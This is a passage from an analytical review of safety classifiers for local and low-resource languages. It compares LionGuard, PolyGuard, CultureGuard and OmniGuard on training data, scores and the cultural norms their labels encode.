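*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes a classifier for Singlish, a creole based on English that borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found its candidate texts without using a global moderation tool. One Singlish slur for Indian nationals is also the acronym of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, so it is easy to mistake for an economic term.

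The team started with 8.9 million comments from local forums. It took 69,000 from threads that discussed controversial local topics or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest. Three language models then labelled every selected comment, using instructions that explained common slang. The team therefore did not assume that the randomly chosen comments were harmless, although the models could still mislabel some.

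LionGuard had a recall of 81% in the test, compared with 56% for OpenAI's moderation tool, but its precision was lower (63% against 74%). The three models that labelled its training data also labelled the test data, so part of LionGuard's advantage may come from having learned how those models label text.

The clearest evidence for local data comes from the next version. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, trained the same classifier on different data and compared the average F1:

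| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Public English datasets only | 45.3 |
| Singaporean comments only | 80.3 |
| Both | 81.5 |

The team also had a language model translate the local comments into Malay and Tamil, but adding the translations lowered F1. After reading the translations, the team suspected that the model had lost the toxicity or got the context wrong.

LionGuard 2 takes much less computing to train than TWGuard. It is a classifier with 0.85 million parameters that classifies text using vectors from an OpenAI embedding model. In a pilot test, training it took a minute on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a large graphics card. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scored about the same as the classifier on the team's own test (82.1 against 82.9) and higher on a public Singlish benchmark (89.8 against 85.8). A developer elsewhere could reasonably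 try the small classifier first, though it depends on an embedding model that OpenAI may change or withdraw.

The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2 in its own systems, but the guard is still weak in Tamil. Its Tamil F1 on the same benchmark was 66.6, compared with 73.0 for Llama Guard 4. Its training data contains almost no Tamil, and adding Tamil translations made the guard worse. Sangfor's one failed update was also in a language that its data generators wrote poorly.

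### Translating English data

Most languages have no labelled local dataset, so developers often translate an English one. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, of which 1.47 million are machine translations and about 430,000 come from real conversations. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, notes this heavy reliance on machine translation.

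Kumar and colleagues trained guards on each part separately. For the version built on Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, the two parts gave the following scores:

| Test | Translations only | Real conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard's own test (F1) | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Outside multilingual tests (F1) | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| Other outside tests (recall) | 79.8 | 82.3 |

Training on the translated data gave far better results only on PolyGuard's own test, which also consists of translations. On the outside tests, training on real conversations worked as well or better with less than a third as many examples. The finished guard still had trouble with prompts that mixed languages. On one set of attacks, its F1 fell from 94.1 in English to 88.6 in mixed-language text. This matters in Taiwan, where people often mix Mandarin and Hokkien.

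NVIDIA tried to make translations more local in *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025). One language model picked out the English examples tied to a particular culture, and another replaced names, festivals, food and other references with ones from the target culture. Google Translate then translated the adapted text. The process needs no human input and produced 386,661 examples in nine languages.

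Adaptation raised the average F1 across eight tests from 81.7 to 82.8. About half of that gain came from PolyGuard's test prompts. On RTP-LX, a dataset that people translated and labelled to capture culturally specific toxicity, F1 fell from 90.4 to 89.9. These results are weak evidence that the adaptation taught the guard much about local harm. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that working in English with fixed harm categories may miss linguistic nuances and harms specific to one culture. In the TWGuard developers' comparison, the finished NVIDIA guard flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless Taiwanese prompts, but its F1 was below TWGuard's even though it was trained on more than twice as much Mandarin data.

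A different method looks for a layer inside a chat model where the language of a text matters little. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured this for each layer with

U = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the layer's vector for an English sentence, lᵢ is the vector for its translation, and lⱼ is the vector for the translation of some other sentence. U is high when the vector for a sentence is close to that of its translation and far from those of other translations. The team chose layer 57 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained a small classifier on its vectors, using 2,800 English examples and their translations. Its accuracy averaged 86.2% across 53 natural languages. On six multilingual datasets, OmniGuard averaged 86.4%, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard.

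OmniGuard's accuracy was above 93% on four of the six datasets but only 68.7% on Thai tweets and 73.1% on Ukrainian texts. The four easier sets appear to contain only harmful prompts, so the comparison is rough. Still, the method depends on the chat model understanding the text. OmniGuard can recognise a Thai version of a known threat, but if the chat model has never learned a local insult, the insult's vector will not lie near that of its English equivalent. Like Anthropic's probes, OmniGuard also needs access to the chat model's internal vectors.

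### Whose norms the labels encode

These projects differ in who decides what counts as harmful:

| Guard | Source of the harm categories | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| TWGuard | Llama Guard | People for unsafe prompts, global tools for most harmless ones |
| LionGuard, first version | Commercial guards and Singapore's internet codes | Three American language models |
| LionGuard 2 | A set of categories for Singapore | The three models that agreed best with six people |
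| CultureGuard | An English dataset | The English labels, with checks by language models |
| PolyGuard | An industry standard that Llama Guard also uses | Mostly English labels, carried over to translations |

Chu and colleagues argue that communities should set their own safety standards instead of accepting those of dominant languages. They point out that a prompt about same-sex marriage, which Taiwan legalised in 2019, might deserve a different label in Singapore. The same applies to the political false alarms. A request to speak as Taiwan's president is ordinary political discussion under TWGuard's labels, but a guard that enforces Sangfor's rule on territorial sovereignty might flag it and be correct under that rule.

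CultureGuard's method allows less disagreement between cultures about what is harmful. After adapting an example to a new culture, the system keeps it only if a panel of language models gives it the same label as the English original. This removes examples that adaptation has spoiled, but it also removes any that are harmful in one culture and acceptable in the other. The guard can therefore learn local names for things labeled harmful in the English dataset, but not different standards of harm.

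Local labels don't settle the question either, because people in the same place disagree. Foo and Khoo asked 95 workers who understood Singlish to label 11,997 texts, with three workers for each text. All three agreed on whether a text was safe for only 52.9% of the texts. They agreed on self-harm 95.5% of the time but on toxicity 67.3% of the time.

Foo and Khoo conclude that well-instructed language models can label texts more accurately and consistently than crowd workers. But their evidence comes from the easy cases, where the workers all agreed with each other and so did the models. The two groups gave the same label to 94.1% of these texts, but there were only 3,332 of them, or 28% of the sample. On the rest, three American models may agree because they had similar training, so their agreement would not show that Singaporeans would choose the same label. Tan and colleagues partly addressed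 this by choosing models that matched human annotators, but they had only six annotators, too few to represent a country.

TWGuard has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The paper's acknowledgements name two people who helped with annotation. The crude question about sex is labelled unsafe, though other Taiwanese readers might find it merely rude. The team dropped 420 of the 2,009 forum posts because the annotators were unsure or the post fell outside the criteria. That avoids training on arbitrary labels, but it leaves many of the disputed cases out of both the training data and the test, so the high scores are weak evidence of how the guard will treat them. Keeping each annotator's original label alongside the agreed one would let an operator see which labels people dispute and set a policy for those cases.
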